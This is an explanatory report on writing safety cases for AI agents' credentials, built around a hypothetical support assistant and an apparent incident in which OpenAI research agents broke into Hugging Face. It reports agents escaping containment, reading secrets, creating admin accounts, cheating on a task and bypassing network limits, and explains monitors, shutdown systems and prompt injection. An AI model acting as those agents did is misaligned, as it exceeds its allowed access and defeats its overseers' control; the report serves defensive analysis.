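Official guidance on agents is still incomplete. The September document covers the signed tokens that agents use but not the wider risks of giving agents access. A company that follows it can cite it as evidence about its tokens, but not as evidence that its agent is safe. NIST and CISA are still writing guidelines on the wider risks. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series on agent identity in October.

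### Which controls help against which threat

OWASP's list ends with "Rogue Agents", which Astrix summarizes as compromised or misaligned agents that depart from their intended behavior. Many of the controls described above work against either compromise or misalignment, but not both. Controls that limit what the agent's account can do, such as narrow permissions and caps, also limit the harm from prompt injection.

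| Control | Against a thief | Against a misaligned agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove credentials the agent doesn't need | Helps | Helps |
| Give each agent its own identity | Helps the company cut off one agent without stopping others | Helps in the same way |
| Use workload identity instead of a stored password | Helps, unless the thief can run code as the agent | Little effect |
| Narrow permissions, with a token for each ticket | Helps | Helps |
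| Cap spending and the number of records | Helps | Helps |
| Have a separate service attach the keys | Prevents theft through the model, but not misuse of the agent | Prevents the model from leaking keys, but not from misusing its access |
| Shorten token lifetimes | Helps, unless the thief can renew the token | Little effect while the software keeps renewing it |
| Tie tokens to a private key | Helps against copied tokens, but much less against a thief on the machine | Little effect on the agent's own token; helps if it finds someone else's |
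| Rotate keys | Helps if the thief can't reach the new key | Little effect, because the agent receives the new key |

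## Detecting misuse, finding out who was acting and cutting off access

Suppose a customer of the broadband company complains that her bills are going to an address where she has never lived. The database log shows that the support assistant's account changed the address at 2:02 p.m. on Tuesday. The company needs other records to find out whether a thief, a planted instruction or the model alone caused the change.

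### What to record

An investigator has to trace the change from the database back to whoever or whatever started it. The company can make this possible by keeping four records for every action. In the table, a run is the assistant's work on one ticket.

| Record | Example for the changed address | What the investigator learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity of the agent and the run | Support assistant, run 8841 | Which agent acted, and during which job |
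| Origin of the request | The assistant's usual server | Whether the request came from where the agent runs |
| The instruction behind the run | Ticket 5127, sent from another customer's account | Who asked for something, and what |
| The model output behind the action | Output 3 of run 8841, asking for the new address | Whether the model requested the change |

The surrounding software should create the run and output numbers and attach them to each database request, so that the database's log also contains them. Matching records by time alone is unreliable when many runs overlap.

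Tracing an action to a particular agent is much harder when agents share a login. For example, OpenAI's agents shared a login for the package service, so the login couldn't show which of them had left a note there.

To link a person's instruction to an action, the company has to save everything the model received, because planted text could be anywhere in it. The log will contain customers' details and perhaps passwords they pasted into tickets. The company should remove any passwords before saving the text and let few people read the rest, so that the log doesn't become another target for attackers.

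Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, calls keeping close track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it has monitored far more since. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

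Good records also don't help if nobody acts on them. On June 27, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to the cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the package service to post messages to each other. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. People who run a hacking test expect to see hacking, much as METR's staff expected odd errors.

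### When no model output matches an action

The assistant's software should change a record only when the model outputs a request for it. If a change was made with the assistant's token but the model output no request for it, that suggests the token was stolen.

If there is a matching output, the request did come through the model, and the investigator has to look at what the model had read:

- If the ticket contains text telling the assistant to change another customer's address, the cause is probably prompt injection.
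- If the order came from the operator's session and she didn't give it, someone may have stolen the session.
- If nothing the model read called for the change, the cause is probably misalignment.

The conclusion that the model was misaligned is the least certain because it depends on finding no planted text. An investigator may overlook such text, especially if it looks like an ordinary note.

An unmatched change can also have an innocent cause. The logging software may have lost a record, or an employee may have run a maintenance script under the assistant's account. To see how much this matters, suppose that the assistant makes 100,000 changes a year, the company loses the model output for one in every 1,000, and a thief makes five changes with a stolen token. About 100 of the assistant's own changes will have no match, so the chance that any given unmatched change is the thief's is:

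5 ÷ (5 + 100) ≈ 5%

If the company loses only one output in 100,000, the chance rises to 5 ÷ (5 + 1), or about 83%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company should measure how often its own logging fails before using unmatched changes as an alarm. Other signs, such as a request from an unfamiliar server, can raise the odds, but they are less useful if the thief is working from the assistant's own server.

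All of this assumes that nobody has altered the logs. Someone who can write to them can remove records or add false ones, so the company should send copies to a separate system that neither the agent nor its operator can change. The company should also protect the credentials for that system. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from the service where the company stored them, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to alter any monitoring records.

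### Why Moltbook's posts were poor evidence

Readers of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had none of these records. In late January 2026, people shared its posts as examples of what agents do on their own, such as discussing how to talk to one another in private. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent", meaning it resembled the start of a runaway rise in AI abilities.

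The site's founder said AI had written all of its code. 404 Media reported that the site's database was open to outsiders, a fault that the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly and the company Wiz had found independently. The fault exposed the keys of about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Outsiders could also edit existing posts without a key, which Wiz confirmed by changing one.

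Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31. The site closed access to the agents' keys by 23:29, but outsiders could still change posts until 00:44 on February 1, and the last fix came at 01:00. Wiz's timeline lists database repairs but doesn't mention replacing the keys, so any copied keys may have kept working.

The damage could also have spread beyond the site. The database held 4,060 private conversations between agents, and some of these conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys.

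Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, an average of 88 each, and nothing stopped one person from registering millions. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, reports that the vast majority of the agents were not autonomous. The number of owners doesn't establish this, because one person can start 88 agents and leave them to run by themselves.

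The findings do show that a reader had no way to tell where a post came from. Its author could have been:

- a model that its owner had left to post whatever it produced
- a model whose owner had told it what to write
- a person posting under an agent's name
- a stranger who had the agent's key or had edited the post

Only posts of the first kind are good evidence of how agents behave without close direction. To identify them, a researcher would have had to match each post to the owner's record of what the model read and wrote. Even then, 88 agents with the same owner might all have had the same instructions, so 1.5 million agents could never have provided 1.5 million independent observations.

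Agents also read the posts, so someone who edited one could have planted instructions for many agents at once. The agents would then really have behaved strangely, but because of the instructions rather than spontaneously. Wiz showed that this was possible but reports no case of it.

Karpathy later called Moltbook "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such agents on their own computers. A company should be just as careful with a strange message or database change made under its own agent's name, and shouldn't treat it as evidence about the model until someone has matched it to a model output.

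### How OpenAI learned that the intruder was its own

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they ran on. It first tried to analyze its records of the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

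Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which Schneier on Security reproduces, sorts the agents' recovered actions into about 6,280 groups. Hugging Face matched logs from a sandbox the agents had used with logs from its own platform. The agents had encrypted many of their commands and files, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of them. The reconstruction mainly showed what the agents had done, while OpenAI held the records of who had started them.

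OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI's technical report came out later and is more detailed, so July 17 is probably right.

On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in its cybersecurity test. Nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account the agents had used. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the break-in.

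The matching credentials suggested a connection but didn't prove it, because two unrelated intruders could have obtained them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. The address alone might have meant that a criminal had broken into OpenAI and was using its machines. Combined with OpenAI's records of its agents, however, these matches made other explanations unlikely.

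On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models had carried out the attack. A week later it added that they had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. Identifying the intruder had taken a week from the end of the intrusion, even though both companies had extensive logs and were willing to share what they found.

Outsiders may be less able to establish who was acting. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the research organization Transluce found agents, apparently linked to OpenAI, trying to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the article appeared in late September. A company that runs agents can at least keep a searchable record of every outside system they contact, so that it can answer quickly when someone asks whether its agents were involved.

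### What to do first

The support assistant's operator may not know at the start of an incident whether a thief or the model is responsible. The same order of response is reasonable either way:

1. Stop the agent, preferably by pausing it so that its working data survives.
2. Revoke its credentials, including refresh tokens, and end the operator's open sessions.
3. Preserve the evidence, including the logs, the model's inputs and outputs, the agent's instructions and settings, and the exact version of the model.
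4. Trace every other credential that the agent or a thief could have reached, and revoke those too.
5. Issue new credentials once the leak is closed, and restart the agent only when the company knows what went wrong.

Stopping the agent comes before investigating because the agent can do a lot of damage in the meantime. On July 19, OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert. At 16:48 they created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. A faster stop would have left far fewer credentials to trace and replace.

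Stopping the agent doesn't stop a thief who is using a copied token from another computer, so the agent's credentials also need to be revoked quickly. If two people are on duty, one can stop the agent while the other revokes its credentials.

Leaving stolen credentials active is hard to justify when they can change customers' records, and the company can usually preserve its logs without leaving access open. Some investigators might still prefer to wait, because revoking the credentials warns the thief and ends the chance to watch. Waiting could be worthwhile if the credentials opened only a decoy.

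Preserving evidence mattered in July. If OpenAI had simply deleted the files in the outside storage account, it would have lost the Hugging Face credentials that led it to the answer.

The list of the agent's own credentials is only a starting point for tracing what it could have reached. TechSpot describes a separate incident in which an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub token while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. That token belonged to a person, so a list of the agent's credentials might not have included it. Intruders can also create access the company never issued. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts its agents had made.

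### Why new keys and a new model fix different problems

Revoking a key doesn't change a misaligned model's tendencies, which are in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI's agents, for example, were back on the internet within days of losing their credentials in early July.

The database checks the agent's token, not the model's weights, so retraining the model doesn't by itself block a stolen token. A thief who copied the support assistant's token in March could still use it after the company switched to a better model in April, as long as the token or its refresh token still worked.

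The company also has to find every copy of a bad model, as it does with a leaked key. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model and its relatives, and the company had locked the models' weights. It later found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down on July 29.

### Halting a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains how it works:

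1. A monitoring system or a person decides to stop a job and sends its identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because the software keeps a temporary copy of each job's permission and may not register the change at once. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again. METR's researcher had a dashboard that did the opposite and let everyone in when its login check failed.

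OpenAI says Control Room connects every research job that uses model output, including training, evaluation and data processing. 凤凰网 says it covers only research with OpenAI's most advanced models so far, with other research still being added. Neither description includes customer products, which have their own shutdown arrangements. A company whose support assistant runs on an OpenAI model therefore can't cite the 35-second limit in its safety case.

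The limit also leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Under rules it published in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, more than an hour could pass before the model stops, and the halt itself would account for about 1% of that time. The monitoring system can also pause some jobs automatically, which would be much faster.

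OpenAI says the monitoring it had when it published its technical report would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but when it published the report, OpenAI already knew what the monitoring had to catch.

Stopping a model's output prevents it from choosing new actions, whether the model is misaligned or a thief is giving it orders. It doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In July, OpenAI's agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the model would have ended the agents' commands, but Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove the program. Stopping the model also wouldn't affect a thief using a stolen token on another computer.

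A company also needs to know that its shutdown mechanism works. One of OpenAI's research models got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot on September 20, before the company announced Control Room. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. A practice run might have revealed the fault earlier, and the broadband company could hold one for its support assistant at a quiet time.

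## Writing claims about the surrounding software into a safety case

Before deploying its support assistant, the broadband company has to explain in its safety case why a thief is unlikely to do serious harm with the assistant's credentials. Safety engineers dealt with a similar problem before AI agents existed, when they began connecting medical devices and industrial equipment to ordinary computer networks.

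*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) argues that safety-critical systems have to be secure to be safe. An attacker who gets control of a system can use it to harm the people around it. The paper describes safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from its environment. Engineers long treated the two as separate subjects with separate standards.

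### What attackers change in an existing safety case

Bloomfield and colleagues use the structure of claims, arguments and evidence. They call the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim the warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In the support assistant's small safety case, the warrant relied on the assumption that every change made through the assistant's account would come from the model. That assumption is false if a thief uses the database token to make changes.

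Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate what else attackers change by outlining a safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. They divide the main claim, that the device works acceptably, into claims about the present and the future, then into claims about the device's settings, its users' training, its supply chain and its design. Adding attackers to the case doesn't change the hazards, but it may change the likelihood of an accident because somebody may be trying to cause one.

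| Part of the device's case | What Bloomfield and colleagues add | Equivalent for the support assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The environment | Who might attack, and with what resources | Criminals with stolen passwords, and customers who plant text in tickets |
| Confidentiality | A claim that the device leaks nothing that makes an attack much easier | The assistant does not reveal its tokens |
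| The supply chain | Closer scrutiny of whether the delivered device matches the one that someone evaluated | The model and software in use match the versions in the trial |
| The future | A claim about detecting and responding to malicious events | The company can notice a stolen token and revoke it |
| The evidence | The possibility that a testing tool deliberately leaves out findings | Nobody has altered the trial results or the logs |

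The supply chain claim is hard to support because the software can change after a company tests it. The LiteLLM release that collected credentials came through the usual channel, so a company could have tested one version on Monday and installed the tampered one on Wednesday, making the claim false without any change to its wording.

Security measures can also conflict with safety. Suppose the assistant's control panel locks after three wrong passwords. This slows a thief who is guessing, but it could also prevent the operator from stopping the assistant during an incident. The safety case should describe the compromise, such as a separate stop button that gives no other access.

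Bloomfield and colleagues suggest matching each security claim with controls from a published catalogue. For the claim about a device's settings, they list controls such as account management, separation of duties and least privilege. Matching is a good way to find gaps, but it shows only that a suitable control exists, and the company still has to show that its own version works. Bloomfield and colleagues outline an example for an imaginary device, and they don't test whether safety cases written this way prevent more accidents.

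### "The support assistant cannot issue large refunds"

Suppose the broadband company now wants its assistant to refund customers for outages. The assistant may refund up to $50, and the billing manager must approve anything larger. The company's draft safety case claims that the assistant cannot issue large refunds.

This claim is too vague to test. It doesn't cover ten refunds of $50 to the same customer. It also leaves unclear whether "the support assistant" means the model or the account that the model uses. If it means the model, a thief could copy the assistant's token, send out a $5,000 refund and leave the claim true. A better version would be:

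*No customer receives more than $50 in refunds in a month through the assistant's account unless the billing manager has approved it.*

The company can divide this into smaller claims and collect evidence for each:

| Sub-claim | What it depends on | Evidence | How it could become false after approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The payment system rejects unapproved refunds above the limit | The payment system | Test requests above the limit, sent with a valid token | Someone raises the limit during a long outage and forgets to lower it |
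| Only the billing manager can approve larger refunds | Credentials | A list of accounts that can approve refunds, and a failed attempt to approve one with the assistant's token | A thief takes over the manager's session, or an administrator gives another account the same permission |
| Changing the limit takes two administrators | Credentials | A failed attempt to change it with one login | Both administrators store their passwords in the same place, and a thief finds them |
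| The assistant accurately describes each refund that it asks the manager to approve | The model | A trial on tickets where the testers know the right answer, some with planted text | The company changes the model or its instructions |
| The assistant does not use a manager's or administrator's credentials | The model and credentials | Tests with decoy passwords, and searches of tickets for real ones | An employee pastes a password into a ticket, and a newer model uses it |

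The safety case includes the claim about accurate descriptions because approval means little if the manager doesn't know what she is approving. If the assistant invented an outage and she approved a $500 refund for it, the main claim would still be true. Someone with the assistant's token might also be able to send her false requests. The company can reduce both risks by showing her the customer's original ticket and the outage records next to the assistant's description.

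If one administrator account controls both the limit and the list of people who can approve refunds, a thief needs only that account to defeat both the limit and the manager's approval. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that attacks can undermine the independence of safety barriers in this way. The company should therefore check which accounts can change each barrier before it counts them as separate.

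The main claim also doesn't cover total refunds. A thief with the assistant's token could send $50 to each of a thousand customers while the claim remained true. The company would need another claim about the total the account can refund in a day.

### How a thief weakens the results of an alignment test

If the company had put the $50 limit only in the model's instructions, its safety case would depend on a test of whether the model follows them.

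Suppose that testers send the model 10,000 requests for large refunds and it issues none without approval. The true failure rate could still be slightly above zero. If the rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent requests is (1 − *q*)^10,000. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies:

(1 − *q*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 0.0003

If the assistant receives 20,000 such requests a year and they resemble those in the test, the company can be fairly confident that the model will wrongly issue, on average, no more than about six large refunds a year (20,000 × 0.0003).

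Now suppose that there is a 2% chance each year that a thief copies the token, and that such a thief would issue 200 large refunds before anyone noticed. This adds an average of four a year (0.02 × 200). These figures are invented, but they show what happens as the company does more testing:

| Requests in the test, with no failures | Upper estimate for the model | Average from theft | Total per year |
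| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 4 | about 4.1 |

The first extension of the test is worthwhile because it cuts the total by more than half. The next extension uses 900,000 more requests but hardly changes the total, because the thief never sends a request to the model.

Moving the limit into the payment system reduces both numbers, since the system rejects a large refund whether the model or a thief requests it. The company would then need the alignment test mainly for the claims about accurate descriptions and other people's credentials.

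### Noticing when an approved claim has become false

A claim about a model usually becomes false when someone makes a change that the company can record, such as installing a new version or rewriting the instructions. The company can require that any such change reopen the safety case. This rule may miss some cases, such as when a provider updates a model without much notice or an attacker finds a new kind of planted text.

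A claim about a credential can become false without any change to the company's own systems, for example when someone copies the assistant's token. LiteLLM's master key was exposed for about five months before the attacker used it. The safety case should therefore set a date for the next check of each claim about credentials and list events that would prompt an earlier one, such as a provider's warning or an unexplained bill.

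Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and to include foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. For the broadband company, "someone other than the billing manager can approve refunds" would be one such condition. It is specific enough for an employee to check every month.

### What OpenAI asks of its own safety cases

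*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". For an agent, that context includes the people who may hold its credentials. AI developers' own documents cover this unevenly, partly because most are about models rather than customers' agents.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, gives guidelines for training the most capable models. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aircraft or nuclear plants.

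According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, the guidelines call for several layers of infrastructure protection around the sandbox and the research systems beneath it, constant attempts to find weaknesses, and records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. For model behavior, they call for staff to repair training tasks that reward cheating and to track whether models act differently when they recognize a test. If an urgent alert goes unacknowledged for too long, the training run stops automatically.

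The review process would also work well for credentials. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new security flaw might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI is supposed to immediately start pausing every affected run.

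A dissenting reviewer at the broadband company might have asked what would happen if someone else had the assistant's token. But 华尔街见闻 mentions no requirement to list the credentials that agents can reach or to show how quickly staff can revoke them, so a training run could meet every requirement the outlet reports and still give hundreds of agents the same login.

In August, OpenAI said it was removing vulnerable shared services and reducing "standing privileges" (permissions an account holds all the time). It also said it had designed its new network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not, by itself, open a route to the internet. This last claim is a good one for a safety case because testers can try to disprove it.

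In September, a research model found a partial route to the internet anyway. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the model contacted the outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up the network addresses of websites. OpenAI then blocked the route in two independent layers. The incident shows why a description of a design is weaker evidence than a test of the running system. It doesn't necessarily disprove the August claim, because OpenAI was still moving work to its new environments when it made that claim.

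### Different safeguards as a model moves toward the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection: the model's alignment, limits on what it can reach, systems that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. How much it relies on each changes from stage to stage.

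During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with tools.

Once employees start using a model in their daily work, it may have access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and relies more on alignment, blocking and monitoring from then on. Before employees start using the model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions. It monitors especially for models that send confidential information where it shouldn't go.

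After public release, isolation is no longer one of the main protections. OpenAI's investigators look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying the model's abilities, and for misaligned behavior by the model. These searches could catch a thief who uses a stolen key for a crime, but probably not one who uses it to translate documents.

OpenAI can't control all the systems its customers connect to a model, so it is reasonable for the company to rely more on alignment after release. But this leaves the customers responsible for the credentials. The broadband company could cite OpenAI's tests as evidence about the model in its assistant, but it would have to produce its own evidence about the payment system, the billing manager's login and the assistant's tokens.

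OpenAI addresses agents' credentials in its engineering advice. Its post about running persistent agents such as OpenClaw lists agent identity as a safeguard, along with sandboxes and trusted services that control the agents. A company writing a safety case may therefore find more useful material on credentials in this advice than in the risk documents.

### A framework built around very large harms

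OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The harm from even a very bad week of false refunds would fall far below these levels.

OpenAI commits to encrypting unreleased model weights, requiring more than one person to approve access to them, and limiting who can use unreleased models. It also commits to outside audits and penetration tests. The framework's section on insider threats lists isolating models alongside screening employees, which fits the earlier comparison between misaligned agents and dishonest staff. These measures would make a model harder to steal, but the framework contains no specific rules for the keys and tokens that agents use to act in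 other systems.

For model behavior, OpenAI uses three levels of "loss of control" risk. At the lowest level, a model deceives people only in narrow situations when strongly prompted to. At the middle level, it can reliably avoid detection in many kinds of tests. At the highest level, people cannot reliably tell whether it is escaping human control, even by monitoring its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory.

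OpenAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A thief who changes the operator's password could cause this. But OpenAI lists misalignment, deception and self-improvement as the causes, and its three rating levels measure what the model can do. A well-behaved agent controlled by a thief would therefore get a low rating, even though its owner had lost control of it.

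The same problem affects rules about when to stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks of a highly capable model before releasing it and, at the "Critical" level, to have safeguards in place during development too. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out that the framework is a voluntary commitment, although the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to adopt a policy of this kind.

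Stopping rules based on capability are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares developers' policies, describes commitments to halt deployment or development if dangerous capabilities appear before suitable protections are ready. A stolen key doesn't change a model's capabilities, so it would not trigger such a rule. The support assistant also needs a rule for this case, such as stopping refunds whenever the company can't account for every copy of the payment token.

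### Anthropic's first report on sabotage

Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 is a safety case about misalignment in a model already in use. Bowman (2025) discusses it in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report identifies nine representative ways the model's behavior could lead to a catastrophe.

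According to Bowman, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. Safety researchers usually divide the safety argument for a model into three parts: whether it can cause serious harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether other safeguards would stop it. Bowman found this approach inadequate for today's models, and work with real systems revealed constraints that had not come up in earlier hypothetical exercises.

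The report concerns misalignment, so it shouldn't count as evidence that outsiders can't steal an agent's credentials. But credentials still matter to its argument. If Claude is acceptably safe only because Anthropic monitors it, anyone who can switch off the monitoring, whether a thief or Claude itself, can undermine the safety case. A misalignment case that relies on monitoring therefore needs evidence about who holds the monitoring system's credentials. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security sensors, which shows that this concern is realistic.

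The report covers a Claude model from 2025, and its results don't carry over to Anthropic's current models. But the report took 60 pages to address misalignment alone, so a company that addresses misalignment, theft and prompt injection in a few paragraphs has probably left something out.

### European and Californian requirements

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. According to OpenAI, both require developers to publish how they assess and reduce the most serious risks, and to report on individual models. OpenAI says it explains how it provides adequate cybersecurity for its models because of the EU Code, but it applies the same security measures throughout.

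OpenAI's account differs most clearly in how it keeps the argument up to date. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its report if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting them no longer holds. A serious incident could trigger this, and so could connecting the model to OpenAI's own systems in a way that makes it more dangerous. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and it can decide against an update just because the model's capabilities haven't changed much.

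For California, OpenAI emphasizes catastrophic risks and the reporting of "critical safety incidents". It has separate plans for responding to AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. An agent acting on stolen credentials could fall under either plan, and staff may not know at first whether the cause is a thief or a misaligned model. The safety case should specify who takes charge until they find out.

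METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy that links to the EU Code's safety and security chapter, has sections on independent assessors, record keeping and readiness for serious incidents. These are useful headings for any agent's safety case, but a company could complete every section without mentioning access tokens.

Regulators may also find it hard to check whether a developer has kept its promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and found that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify. For example, OpenAI's framework says that OpenAI "may" monitor and log how it grants people access to unreleased models, and that it will update its reports "as appropriate". An auditor can't easily show that a company has broken promises like these. The claim about refunds is easier to check, because a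 single unapproved refund of $51 would disprove it.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court may have to consider whether the safeguards were good enough, but this is still an allegation, so a safety case shouldn't cite it as proof that any particular safeguard was inadequate.

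## Deciding how much of the safety case the surrounding software should take

With limited time before launch, the broadband company could spend another month either testing the support assistant's model or working on the assistant's tokens, permissions and logs. Some security specialists would start with the surrounding software, some safety researchers with the model, and others would assess the two together.

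People who disagree about how much the safety case should rely on the surrounding software are partly answering different questions. One is whether theft or misalignment is likely to do more harm, and the other is which part of the system the company should rely on to prevent it. Someone can think misalignment is the greater danger and still want to contain it mainly with software.

### The case for starting with the software

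The simplest argument for relying on the surrounding software is that attackers often steal credentials, and the remedies have existed for years. The evidence is also easier to check. An auditor can try a revoked token and confirm that it fails, but nobody can inspect a model's aims so directly.

Much of the recent support for this position comes from the attack on Hugging Face, even though no outsider directed it. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* summarizes a panel held soon after the attack. Joshua Wright, who teaches at the institute, found no new techniques in the attack. Ciaran Martin, who runs the institute's network for security leaders, said the model did what it was told but should not have been able to, so he called the attack a failure of testing and containment. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, also says the model did exactly what it was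 told.

Later evidence has weakened that description. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that the test told agents to use "the intended method". METR later found that some agents recognized the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Wright's point is more convincing, because a criminal could have exploited the same kinds of weakness.

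In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the attack more of a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would examine the program around the model before blaming the model's aims. OpenAI's preliminary experiments with Codex give this view some support, since running the model with a different program and instructions greatly reduced its attempts to break into other systems.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three US universities and elsewhere, develops the argument furthest. It recommends treating the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program. A checkpoint outside the model would check every action the agent requests against explicit rules, applying the same rules whether the request comes from planted text, a mistake or a misaligned aim.

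If the checkpoint works and the company only ever narrows the list of permitted actions, everything the checkpoint blocked before stays blocked, which is useful for a safety case. Retraining a model gives no such guarantee, because the new version may lose one bad behavior and gain another.

However, the checkpoint can't catch misuse of permissions the support assistant already has. The assistant is allowed to close tickets, so a permission rule won't stop it from closing one that isn't resolved. The paper describes making rules match what people intend as an unsolved problem. It also doesn't count a blocked action as a security violation, which is reasonable for security, but a safety case should still record the attempt. If the assistant requests a forbidden refund every week, something is wrong with the model even if every request is blocked.

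The paper also assumes that nobody has tampered with the rules or the checkpoint. A thief in the operator's session might be able to rewrite the rules, and one with a copied database token could bypass a checkpoint that sits in the assistant's own software. So a company that accepts the paper's whole argument still needs separate evidence about its credentials.

The most serious objection to relying on software is that a capable agent will eventually find a flaw in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI's containment was incomplete. The package service, for example, could send requests to the internet on the agents' behalf.

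This diagnosis is convincing, but after any escape somebody can say that the containment was incomplete. Before an agent tests its containment, a company needs to know whether that containment is complete. OpenAI's first repairs in July didn't hold for long, so a claim of complete containment needs much better evidence than a list of repairs.

### Nadella's proposal to treat models as insider risks

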